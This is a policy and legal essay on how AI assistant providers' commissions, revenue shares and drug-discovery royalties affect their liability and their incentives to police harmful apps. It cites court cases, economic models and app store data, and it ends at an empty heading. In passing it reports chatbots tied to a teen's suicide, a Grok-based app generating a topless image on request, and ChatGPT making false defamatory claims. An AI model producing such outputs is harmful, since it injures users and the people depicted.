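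The California judges gave the fee a more direct role but never treated it as decisive. In *Bolger*, they cited Amazon's substantial fees along with the facts that it had stored the battery, taken the payment, shipped the package and controlled the seller's contact with the customer. In *Loomis*, Amazon had never handled the hoverboard, but the judges still found that it could be liable. They considered whether Amazon benefited financially from the sale, was necessary in bringing the product to customers, and could influence how the product was distributed. A commission satisfies the first condition but is little evidence of the other two.

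A majority of the Texas judges held that Amazon was not a seller of the remote control under the state's product liability law, because ownership had passed directly from the outside seller to the customer. They reached this conclusion although Amazon had stored and delivered the remote and collected its fees. On that reasoning, the size of Amazon's fee wouldn't matter.

OpenAI would have a good defense against the customer who bought the vase. It never owned, stored or shipped the vase, and the shop took the payment and handled returns. OpenAI would almost certainly win in Texas. In California its risk would be higher, because it earned $4 from the sale and may have been the only reason the customer found the shop. But it had far less control over the pottery shop than Amazon has over its sellers.

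An agent that chooses the shop, fills the cart and pays would look more like a retailer, especially if the customer never saw the shop's name. OpenAI could reduce this risk more by showing the name clearly before each purchase than by dropping its commission.

### Knowing help

A company can also be liable for knowingly helping someone else do wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims' relatives accused Twitter, Facebook and YouTube of aiding a terrorist attack by letting ISIS use their services. The companies knew that ISIS was recruiting there but had treated it like any other user. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because a helper's participation must be "conscious, voluntary, and culpable".

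Apple relies on this decision in the casino case. It offers the same payment tools to every developer, and Davila described the platforms as passive contributors at most. Apple's defense is stronger if it charges everyone the same commission, because that suggests it took no special interest in casinos. The defense would be weaker if a platform's own staff had concluded that a casino developer's games were illegal and the platform then offered the developer a special rate to keep it from leaving. Google has offered such rates to large game companies.

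In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of another victim accused YouTube of sharing advertising revenue with ISIS. In 2021 a Ninth Circuit panel thought Section 230 didn't cover this claim, because paying money to a terrorist group is illegal whatever its videos contain. The panel dismissed the claim anyway for other reasons, and the Supreme Court later set the panel's decision aside. So even when Section 230 doesn't cover a revenue share, the share may not be enough to show that a company knowingly helped.

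### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The clearest case about supplying technology to someone else's AI product began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with the service's chatbots.

The founders of Character Technologies developed chatbot technology at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that Google supplied computing services and contributed to the technology behind the chatbots, and that it knew from its own research how dangerous they could be. In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character's technology and rehire its founders. Google said that the companies were entirely separate and that it had never designed or managed the app.

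In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She found that Google could plausibly be liable as a component maker. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies.

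The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on terms they didn't disclose. No court decided whether the allegations against Google were true or whether they would have made it liable.

Garcia's claims against Google rested on what Google had contributed and what it knew, not on a commission, so a provider that charged only for computing could face the same claims. A revenue share might still be useful evidence. If a provider earned 30% of a companion app's sales and its staff met the developer every month to discuss how to increase them, a jury might find it easier to believe that the provider had helped design the product and understood its risks.

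### Words the assistant writes itself

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. In the casino cases, everyone agrees that outside developers made the apps. An assistant provider may have more trouble meeting this condition because its model writes the answers.

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. Suppose a developer's page in ChatGPT's app directory falsely claims that doctors have approved a diet app. The developer wrote the claim, so OpenAI could probably rely on Section 230. But if a user asks for help losing weight and ChatGPT generates that false claim on its own, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that someone else provided it, even though another company made the app.

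Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't protect text generated by AI. A provider could answer that the law also covers services that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, and that summarizing other people's reviews fits that description. This argument is stronger for an accurate summary of a false review than for a claim the model made up. The user's prompt also shapes the answer, but a user who asks for a safe diet app hasn't asked for false claims about its safety.

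Recommendations fall somewhere in between. The Ninth Circuit has treated using algorithms to recommend some users' posts over others as publishing, so Section 230 protects it. Edelson PC notes that all three judges in a 2026 case, *Doe 1 v. Meta*, disagreed with this result but felt bound by earlier decisions. The rule may change because, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, two women suing over Facebook's alleged role in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar have asked the full court to reconsider how it reads Section 230.

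Even if the rule stays, it may protect only part of what ChatGPT does. Placing the diet app first in a list resembles Facebook choosing which post to show, but writing "this is my pick, and it's safe for people with diabetes" adds a new statement. A court could protect OpenAI's choice of the app and still let the user sue over that statement.

General assurances are harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit has allowed some claims over a company's own false statements. But a California federal judge recently dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it contained many cryptocurrency scams. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found the claims barred by Section 230 but let the plaintiffs revise them. A general promise that a store is safe may be too closely tied to the apps in it to avoid Section 230,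 whereas ChatGPT's statement about diabetes is a specific claim that ChatGPT made itself.

A provider without Section 230 protection can still win in court. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Someone harmed by a bad recommendation would likewise have to show that they relied on it and that the provider was at fault, or meet the requirements of some other law.

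A provider could be legally responsible for failing to disclose its commission. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosing any connection with a seller that might affect how much people trust a recommendation. If ChatGPT called the diet app its pick without mentioning that OpenAI would receive 30% of the subscription, the omission might be deceptive even if everything it said about the app was true. How these guidelines apply to an AI assistant isn't settled, but the share of revenue matters more directly under them than in most of the product liability cases.

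### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Like the American rule for sellers, it makes companies liable for defective products even if they were careful. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. OpenAI could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of ChatGPT, without anyone having to decide whether it is a publisher.

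The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the player who spent $220,000 on casino chips couldn't use it to recover the money. It also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book. Courts will probably have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just bad information.

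An online marketplace is liable for another company's product only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying it. Even then, it can avoid liability if, within a month of the injured person asking, it identifies a responsible company in the EU or the business that supplied the product.

This test does not depend on the size of the marketplace's fee. Suppose a shopper in Dublin asks an assistant for a phone charger, and the assistant replies "I've ordered you the best one" without naming the seller, a small company outside the EU. If the charger starts a fire, the shopper could argue that it seemed to come from the assistant's provider. The provider would have a much better defense if it had shown the seller's name before the purchase, even if it had taken 15% of the price. It could also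 dispute whether an assistant counts as a marketplace.

The rules for components are stricter. If a tutoring app harms a student because the AI model inside it is defective, the student can seek full compensation from either the app's developer or the model's provider. This is true whether the developer paid for the model through a share of revenue, a subscription or a charge for each request.

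## Whether a commission makes a provider more careful about harmful products

A provider chooses whether to sell a product, though courts may determine how much it pays for any harm the product causes. Supporters of revenue sharing say a commission makes providers more careful because they lose income when a bad product scares customers away. Critics say it makes them less careful because removing a product that sells well means giving up the commission on its sales. Both effects can occur in the same company, so it helps to estimate the size of each.

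### When a provider keeps a harmful app

Suppose a diet app sells $1 million a year through an assistant and causes an expected $600,000 of harm, mostly to people with diabetes who follow its advice. Whether the provider profits from keeping the app depends on six things:

- *S*, the app's sales
- *H*, the harm it is expected to cause
- *α*, the provider's commission rate
- *λ*, the fraction of the harm that the provider ends up paying for
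- *T*, the sales of all the other products on which the provider earns a commission
- *d*, the fraction of those other sales that it loses if the app damages users' trust

The app brings in *αS*. It costs the provider *λH* in legal bills and *αdT* in lost commissions on other products. So the provider makes more money by keeping the app when

*α*(*S* − *dT*) > *λH*

In the first case, the app has no effect on trust, so *d* is zero, and the provider pays for 10% of the harm, or $60,000. At a 30% commission, the provider earns $300,000 from the app and keeps the app. At 4%, it earns $40,000 and drops the app.

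If taking a commission made the provider liable for 60% of the harm, its legal bill would rise to $360,000 and it would drop the app at a 30% commission too. American courts have rarely given a commission that much weight. The table shows what share of the harm the provider would have to pay for before it had a reason to drop the app.

| Commission | Provider's income from the app | Share of the harm at which it drops the app |
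|---|---|---|
| 4% | $40,000 | 6.7% |
| 15% | $150,000 | 25% |
| 30% | $300,000 | 50% |

The legal bill stays the same whatever the provider charges, so a higher commission makes it easier to absorb.

Reputational losses work differently because they grow with the commission. Suppose the provider's other products have sales of $200 million a year, and a scandal about the diet app would reduce those sales by 0.5%, or $1 million, which equals the app's own sales. The provider then gains nothing from the app at any commission, because the same percentage applies to the sales it would gain and the sales it would lose. Supporters of revenue sharing are right that a provider with a 30% commission has more to lose from a scandal than one with a 4% commission, but it also has more to gain from the app, in the same proportion.

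This changes if the provider has other income. Suppose it also earns $2 billion a year from subscriptions, and the scandal would lead 0.01% of subscribers to cancel. It would lose $200,000 a year in subscriptions, whatever commission it charges. With the $60,000 legal bill, the app would cost it $260,000, so it would drop the app if its commission were 4% but keep it at 30%. A company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, as OpenAI does, has a good reason to protect its reputation, and a large commission on app sales would weaken that reason.

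### The cost of checking, and of removing too much

A provider has to find harmful apps before it can drop them. Suppose one in every 1,000 submissions is as harmful as the diet app, a review catches half of these, and the provider pays for 60% of the harm. With a 30% commission, it loses $60,000 on each harmful app it admits, so a review is worth $30 on average. With a 4% commission, it loses $320,000 on each, so a review is worth $160.

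If the provider charges a 30% commission and pays for only 10% of the harm, the diet app is profitable for the provider and a review is worth nothing to it. The provider might even prefer not to know about the harm.

Making providers pay for more of the harm would fix this, but it could also lead them to remove useful products. Suppose an app that identifies mushrooms sells $20,000 a year. After costs, it is worth $15,000 in total to its users, its developer and the provider, and it has a 1% chance of causing $480,000 of harm. The expected harm is $4,800, so people are better off with the app. A provider that had to pay for all of the harm would keep the app at a 30% commission, which brings in $6,000, but drop it at 4%, which brings in $800. The low commission made the provider more careful about the diet app, but here it would lead the provider to remove a useful product.

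### What economic models find

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) study a platform that can deal with harmful sellers by charging more or by paying to find and block them. They assume that harmful sellers gain more from each interaction with a user than safe sellers do, and that the platform charges every seller the same fixed fee.

Suppose safe sellers gain $10 from each interaction and cause $2 of harm on average, while harmful sellers gain $14 and cause $20 of harm. If nobody has to pay for the harm, the platform charges $10 and both kinds of seller join. Raising the fee would drive away the safe sellers first. The platform also earns $10 from every harmful interaction, so it has no reason to look for the sellers responsible.

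If sellers had to pay for half the harm they caused, safe sellers would gain $9 from each interaction and harmful ones only $4. As long as most sellers were safe, the platform would charge $9, and harmful sellers would stay away even if the platform didn't review them. Hua and Spier therefore find that holding the platform liable is unnecessary when sellers can pay for enough of the harm themselves.

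Many sellers can't pay for the harm they cause, because they have little money or are out of reach of the courts. Hua and Spier find that the platform should then usually pay for some of the harm but not all of it. If a harmful interaction causes $20 of harm and gains the seller $14, it costs society $6. A platform that collected a $10 fee and paid for all of the harm would lose $10 on each interaction, so it would spend too much on blocking them. If it paid for 80% of the harm, or $16, it would lose $6, the same as society. However, this result counts a harmful seller's profit as a benefit to society, which is hard to accept when the seller is a fraudster.

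The case for liability is weaker when users choose what to buy. Buyers will pay less for a store's products if they know it checks sellers poorly, so the store has its own reason to check them carefully. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary and may do damage if buyers can see how carefully the store checks and take all of the harm into account. Liability helps when buyers can't see how a store reviews its products, as is usually the case with app stores, or when a product harms people other than the buyer.

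Hua and Spier complicate the worry about the mushroom app in an extension where reviews sometimes block safe sellers by mistake. Each mistake costs the platform a fee, so it has a reason to review less. They find that the best level of liability is then the same as before or higher.

Hua and Spier's model assumes a fixed fee, which is its main limitation for this question. They assume the platform cannot charge more to sellers it has identified as harmful, and they note that a platform that could do so would have more reason to keep those sellers. A percentage commission has a similar effect whenever harmful products earn more than safe ones.

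A large commission can also drive out safe products before unsafe ones. Suppose two phone chargers each sell for $40, but the safe one costs $30 to make and the unsafe one $20. A 30% commission takes $12 from each sale. The maker of the safe charger then loses $2 per unit, while the maker of the unsafe one still earns $8.

*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models a platform that takes a percentage commission and decides how much to spend on finding sellers who copy other companies' designs or trademarks. The platform's profit is its share of total sales minus the cost of this screening. If screening changes sales, a higher commission increases the effect of that change on the platform's profit, but it doesn't change the cost of screening.

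This gives supporters of revenue sharing a better argument than the one about reputation. If $100,000 of screening would raise total sales by $1 million, a platform with a 30% commission would gain $200,000 from it, while one with a 4% commission would lose $60,000. But in this model screening can also reduce sales, because buyers like cheap copies, and in that case a higher commission gives the platform more reason to avoid screening.

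Jeon and colleagues find that legally requiring a platform to screen more may raise or lower its commission, and may encourage or discourage new products. If the requirement discourages new products, everyone ends up worse off, including the innovators the law was meant to protect. These results cover only a platform that has no rivals and never removes a legitimate product by mistake, and only copies that don't hurt or deceive buyers, so they provide little evidence about harmful products such as a dangerous diet app.

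Together, the models suggest that a commission makes a provider more careful about products that drive customers away, and less careful about products that customers want but that hurt someone else. They also give some support to the argument in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) that economics doesn't justify a broad shield from liability for platforms, because platforms have financial incentives to allow bad actors and can monitor automatically.

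### Scams in Apple's App Store

Scams are where a commission should do the most good, since people who lose money to one app may stop buying others. Apple does put a lot of work into stopping them. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| What Apple did | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewed submissions of new apps and updates | More than 9.1 million |
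| Rejected submissions | More than 2 million |
| Rejected submissions as copies, spam or otherwise misleading | More than 371,000 |
| Rejected submissions with hidden or undocumented features | More than 22,000 |
| Removed apps that had changed after approval in order to commit fraud | Nearly 59,000 |
| Closed developer accounts over fraud concerns | 193,000 |

Apple's rejection rate of roughly 22% doesn't show how well its review works, because a high rate could mean that reviewers are strict or that many people submit bad apps. Apple also gives no estimate of how many harmful apps it missed. The 59,000 apps are a partial count, because each had passed review, typically as something harmless like a puzzle or a calculator. The figures don't show how long Apple took to catch them or how much customers had spent by then.

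The $2.2 billion in Apple's title is the value of the payments Apple blocked, including some made with stolen cards. Apple has a reason to stop stolen-card purchases because they usually end in refunds. But when an app persuades someone to pay $5 a week for nothing useful, the payment is valid and Apple keeps its commission unless the customer complains.

At the Epic v. Apple trial, Epic produced internal Apple messages in which Eric Friedman, who led Apple's work against fraud, compared the company's app review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. His remark was a complaint to colleagues, not a measurement of how well app review worked, and the judge still accepted security as a genuine reason for Apple to control which apps reach iPhones.

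In 2021 The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's App Store and judged 18 of them to be scams. One was a QR code reader that charged for something the iPhone's camera already did. The research firm Appfigures estimated that the 18 apps had taken $48 million from customers, so Apple's share may have been as much as $14.4 million. After the Post asked about the apps, Apple removed about two-thirds of them.

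Fewer than 2% of the apps were scams, which is not a terrible result. But these apps were among the store's best sellers, and Apple could have checked 1,000 of them by hand at very little cost. It also had sales and refund records that reporters didn't have.

### "Nudify" apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people from ordinary photos. They are a harder test than scams of whether a commission makes app stores more careful, because the customer gets what they paid for and the harm falls on the person in the photo. Buyers therefore have little reason to complain, and the stores keep their commission.

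Both stores banned such apps, but anyone could find them by searching. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched the stores for words like "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the apps that came up, along with others on a list from CNBC. It used only the apps' free features and AI-generated photos of fictional women. The group's *Broken Promises* reports that 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's could undress the women or put them in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Thirty-eight of the apps were in both stores.

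The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that these apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. If the stores kept 30% of that, they earned about $35 million in total. The true figure is probably lower because some developers pay reduced rates. Many of the apps had ordinary uses, so not all of this money came from digitally undressing people.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms in Apple's and Google's app stores. Its *Dangerous by Design* found that 18 of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Both stores ran ads for these apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an ad that Apple had sold. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. After CNBC and the Tech Transparency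 Project contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31.

According to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*, Apple responded by removing 15 apps, giving the developers of six others 14 days to fix theirs, and blocking more search terms. It found no violation in the remaining seven. Google removed seven apps. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as sexual content. The researchers included apps that would only produce bikini pictures, and one developer replied that swimwear isn't sexual content.

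In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple then removed several, Pal reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). In October, Apple changed its guidelines to explicitly ban nudify apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors.

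Weeks later, investigators found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that did that. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps looked innocent and revealed their deepfake tools only after users had installed them. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

The commission probably wasn't the main reason these apps survived. Even $35 million is very little for Apple and Google, and knowingly keeping such apps for that money would have been foolish. More likely, the companies didn't look hard enough. The apps in the November network were built to fool reviewers, but in January a few researchers had found dozens just by typing "nudify" into a search bar. The stores removed apps quickly once journalists called, which suggests that they responded more to bad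 publicity than to the harm.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a much larger figure from the Tech Transparency Project, $3.9 billion made by Apple and Google from nudify apps. But that figure includes Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, which many people presumably pay for without wanting to undress anyone. The group had left Grok out of its April count because the app refused the group's requests. Sherman campaigns for tougher action against the stores and wants state attorneys general to hold them accountable.

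One app in the April tests, Uncensored AI, directly involved an assistant provider because it used xAI's Grok to generate images. It produced a topless picture on request. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could make such extreme images, and then tightened the app's settings. Apple had to find this app among millions of submissions, but xAI could have prevented the picture by making Grok refuse such requests from any app. A provider whose model powers a downstream product can often reduce harm with less effort than the store that sells it.

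DreamFace, a video app with about $1 million in lifetime revenue, shows that a harmful product can be changed instead of removed. In January it produced a video of a woman undressing, but by April it would go no further than a bikini. The stores' share of its revenue was at most $300,000, the same as the provider's commission on the imaginary diet app. A provider may make a developer fix a product even when it would be unwilling to remove it, because it can then prevent much of the harm and keep most of its commission.

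### Stores that earned little from sales

Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant have few voice app sales to share, yet their review also seems weak, which suggests that commissions are not the main cause of weak review. Abdi and colleagues found that developers of voice apps saw the platforms' checks as arbitrary, inconsistent and open to influence from contacts inside the companies. Several had found ways to have less of their app checked. Developers also felt that the platforms had pushed legal risk onto them with little support.

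The checks had a gap that also matters for ChatGPT. A voice app ran on a server the developer chose. Developers needed new approval to change what users could say to an app, but not to change the software that wrote its replies. A recipe app could therefore pass review and start asking for medical information the next day.

OpenAI's GPT Store had no sales to share, and its review of the customized versions of ChatGPT it offered seems to have been weak. In 2025, researchers tested 782 of them and found signs that 58.7% broke OpenAI's rules. The researchers chose three categories where rule-breaking was a particular concern, including romantic companions, so the rate across the whole store was probably lower.

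OpenAI's newer program for apps inside ChatGPT has more formal rules. OpenAI reviews each app before listing it in the directory. Apps must follow OpenAI's usage policies, suit all audiences and comply with other companies' terms when using their content. Developers must supply a privacy policy and testing instructions, and may ask only for the information the app needs. When a user first connects an app, ChatGPT shows what types of data the app may receive. The user can disconnect the app at any time.

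The rule that apps must suit all audiences should keep out apps openly marketed as nudify apps, but it won't catch one that hides its purpose. ChatGPT apps also connect to software that developers run themselves, so OpenAI would have to keep testing them after approval to avoid the gap in the voice app checks. No independent audit of these apps is publicly known, so it is too early to say how well OpenAI enforces its rules.

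Alexa and the GPT Store show that a platform can neglect to review products even when it earns little from them. Checking apps costs money, and a store that takes no commission has less income to pay for it. Giving up its commission would remove one of a provider's reasons to keep a harmful app, but wouldn't give it a reason to look for harmful apps.

### Contract terms that could help

A provider could promise to give up its commission on any product that turns out to have broken its rules. It is unclear whether Apple or Google does this for nudify apps, because neither answered the Tech Transparency Project's question about what happens to the money.

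The promise would help only if someone was likely to discover the violation. In the diet app example, with a 30% commission and a $60,000 legal bill, a 50% chance of discovery would cut the provider's expected commission from $300,000 to $150,000, but the provider would still keep the app. The refund and the legal bill together would give it a reason to drop the app only if the chance of discovery were above 80%.

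The refund should depend on whether the product broke the rules, no matter who found out. If the provider owed the refund only when it removed a product, then after a year of selling the diet app it would have to pay $300,000 to remove the app and nothing to leave it up. The provider might keep part of the commission if it found the problem itself. Another option is to hold all commissions in a separate account for six months, so the provider has to wait to learn whether it has earned the money.

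Refunding customers makes sense for a scam, but the customers of a nudify app are the people who misused it. In that case the money should go to the people in the photos, or to a fund for victims if nobody can identify them.

A provider could also hold back some of the developer's share. If it kept 10% of the diet app developer's $700,000 in reserve, there would be $70,000 for injured users even if the developer disappeared. That is a real risk, since the Tech Transparency Project's emails to two of the developers in its April report bounced. Hua and Spier note that a deposit or a nonrefundable application fee would help deter harmful sellers, though the platform would still have to do some checking. But a student with a good app may not be able to wait six months for the withheld money.

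Many platforms ask developers to promise to cover the platform's legal costs. This works if the developer has enough money, because the company that made the product then pays for the harm. The promise is worthless if the developer has no money. If the developer can cover only part of the costs, the promise may do some harm, because a provider that expects to recover its legal costs has less reason to check the app.

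## A share of what customers make with the assistant: royalties and outcome-based pricing

When a drug company designs a molecule with ChatGPT or Claude, a provider that wants a percentage of the drug's sales has to secure it by contract, perhaps a decade before there are any sales. The company doesn't sell the drug through the assistant, so the provider never handles patients' payments and has no store listing to approve or remove.

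### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea in January 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), she wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." The next day, in OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), she said OpenAI could, for example, license its technology to a drug developer and receive a portion of all the drug's sales if it succeeded. She called this "great alignment for us with our customer". The Information reported that at Davos that month she spoke of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered".

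Some reports took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of any discovery made with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant licensing partnerships that large organizations had shown interest in. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* quotes him as saying "that's not something we're doing today" and reports that he said any future deal would be a custom agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

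In February, Sam Altman described a more generous version, in which OpenAI might cover a drug company's computing costs and then "get some royalty" from its discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* adds that he was thinking of research too expensive for customers to fund alone, in which OpenAI might see itself as an investor.

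Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, compared the proposal to offering Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a percentage of his next book. He argued that trials, rather than discovery, are the bottleneck in medicine, and that AI-designed drugs do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. The point about trials is a good reason to keep a royalty small, since the drug company pays for nearly everything after the discovery. The comparison with Word is weaker, because King can easily afford Word, whereas Altman was talking about research that might need more computing than a customer could buy.

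In April OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Neither company responded to The Daily Upside's request for comment for its article *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. As of early December 2026, no assistant provider is publicly known to collect a royalty on a drug.

### What a royalty would reward

Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan says a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval and has an 8% chance of success. He thinks AI could help cut that time to seven or eight years and double the odds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

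Suppose a provider offers free computing in return for 2% of a drug's sales, and the drug, if approved, would sell $1 billion a year for ten years. At a 10% annual discount rate, the royalty is worth about $3.4 million today if the drug has an 8% chance of approval and sales would start in the twelfth year. It is worth about $10.1 million if the chance is 16% and sales would start in the eighth year. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to make its models better at drug development.

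A provider that gave away computing in exchange for a royalty would have almost no reason to want engagement. A chemist who asks ten thousand questions costs the provider more than one who asks ten, and the royalty is the same if both find the same drug. A provider that also charged for use would still earn something from the extra questions, but a long research session is much less worrying than a lonely person's long evening with a companion app.

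Royalties still depend on how much people spend, which can differ from how much they benefit. A weight-loss drug that millions of people take for years would pay a far larger royalty than an antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve, even if the antibiotic saved more lives. A provider choosing which projects get free computing would therefore have a reason to pick the weight-loss drug.

### Biotechnology's reach-through royalties

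In the 1990s, some owners of biotechnology research tools asked for a similar arrangement. A research tool, such as a cell line, a screening test or a genetically engineered mouse, helps scientists find a drug but isn't part of it. The owner would supply the tool cheaply and take a percentage of sales of anything discovered with it. People called this a reach-through royalty because it reached past the tool to the product.

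DuPont sought reach-through rights for the OncoMouse, which was engineered to develop cancer, and for Cre-lox, a method of removing genes from chosen tissues in mice. In *Science* in 1998, the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg described an advantage and a drawback of such deals. A laboratory with little money could start work immediately and pay only if the work succeeded. But a project might depend on many tools, and each owner would have a claim on the result. If a drug needed a dozen tools and each owner took 2% of sales, the owners would take 24% in total, and the company would have to cover the cost of its trials from the rest.

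A university that promised a tool's owner rights in future discoveries might also be unable to offer those rights to a company that wanted to fund the research. Scientists had to wait for their mice while lawyers resolved these conflicts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, worried that such terms were delaying publicly funded work. By 2000 it had reached agreements with DuPont that let academic scientists use both technologies for noncommercial research without reach-through royalties. NIH's 1999 guidelines also discouraged the institutions it funds from imposing such terms on their own tools.

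Royalties on AI models could recreate the stacking problem. A team might design molecules with Claude, analyze results with OpenAI's Rosalind life sciences suite, and predict protein structures with a third company's model. If each provider took 2% of sales, the team would owe 6%, or about a quarter of the profit on a drug with a 25% margin. Drug licenses often limit stacking by letting the seller reduce one royalty, down to an agreed minimum, when it owes others.

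### What patent law allows

The main American precedent is *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969). Hazeltine Research owned several hundred patents on radio and television technology and wanted Zenith to pay a percentage of sales on all its sets, including those that used none of the patents. The US Supreme Court held that a patent owner misuses its patent if it makes a license conditional on royalties from products that don't use the patent. Courts won't enforce a patent while its owner is misusing it. But a royalty on total sales is lawful if both sides choose it because it is easier than working out which products use which patents.

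In *Bayer v. Housey*, the drug company Bayer invoked this rule in a dispute over research tools. Housey owned patents on a method of screening for substances that affect a chosen protein, and its licenses could include a royalty on drugs found that way. In 2002 a federal court in Delaware found no misuse, because Housey had not insisted on that royalty and companies could negotiate another form of payment. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that a drug isn't "made by" a patented method just because someone used the method to identify it, so Housey couldn't use its patents to stop Bayer from importing such a drug.

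An assistant provider would be in a similar position. A patent on its model wouldn't normally cover a molecule that the model suggested, so the provider would have to rely on the customer's promise to pay. *Zenith* limits the use of patents, so it may not apply to a contract that only sells access to a service, though competition law still could. The provider would be safest letting each customer choose between a royalty and an ordinary usage fee. As with any optional revenue share, customers who expected to succeed would then tend to choose the usage fee.

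### How AI drug-discovery deals work

Drug companies already share revenue with specialist AI firms. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, signed a deal with Eli Lilly for $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments and a royalty on sales. Lilly would owe each milestone payment only when a project reached an agreed stage, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales.

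The upfront payment was less than 3% of the possible total before royalties. Recently announced deals have larger potential totals. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Lilly expanded its work with Insilico Medicine in a deal worth up to $2.75 billion, and Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* puts the potential value of Insilico's deal with SK Biopharmaceuticals at more than $2.5 billion. Most drug candidates fail, so the AI firms will probably receive much less than these totals.

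These firms have a better claim to a royalty than a provider that only supplies a model, because they typically take on a specific problem, design molecules for it and hand over candidates ready for further testing. The contract also names the targets at the start, which are the parts of the body's chemistry, often proteins, that the drugs should act on. If the program for a named target produces a drug, the AI firm gets its royalty, and nobody has to calculate how much the AI contributed.

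### How much of a discovery is due to the model

A general-purpose assistant makes that calculation much harder to avoid. Divergence Labs, one of six organizations in Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), wants to treat food allergies by stripping an antibody called IgE off immune cells. According to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, Claude turned that goal into a detailed plan and then produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, almost without supervision. Early screening found 20 that could strip IgE from the cells, including three that did so better than the standard drug.

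Divergence isn't publicly known to owe Anthropic a royalty. If it did owe one, and one of the designs turned out to be worth $100 million, how much of that value came from Claude would depend on the alternative. Without any model there might have been no design, which suggests a large share. But the idea came from Divergence, and another model might have led to a design worth $90 million. Compared with that model, Claude added $10 million, which is also the most Divergence should be willing to pay to use Claude instead. This amount shrinks as rival models improve, even if the models together do more of the work.

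The two companies could partly test this by giving the same problem to another model. They couldn't run this test with a human chemist who already knows the answer. But they would still have to make and screen the second model's designs, and few companies would pay for that just to work out what one owes the other.

A contract could instead make the royalty depend on whether the model's output appears in the project's records. But then a customer might use a different model for the decisive step, or keep worse records. Naming the covered projects in advance avoids this, but the customer may end up paying royalties on a drug the model contributed nothing to, which was the old complaint about reach-through royalties.

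Whichever rule they choose, the contract needs to say who applies it. A scientist whom both sides trust could decide whether a drug belongs to a covered project, and an independent accountant could check the sales figures. Licenses commonly allow one such audit a year and make the seller pay for it if the seller has underpaid by more than about 5%. The contract also has to bind anyone who later buys the rights to the drug.

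Records are a particular problem for AI. If approval takes twelve years, the parties may need to keep prompts, outputs and laboratory notes for two decades, but drug companies usually want AI providers to keep as little of their confidential data as possible. The drug companies could store the records themselves and show them only to the independent expert, but the provider would then have to trust a customer with a financial incentive to lose them.

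### Choosing customers and competing with them

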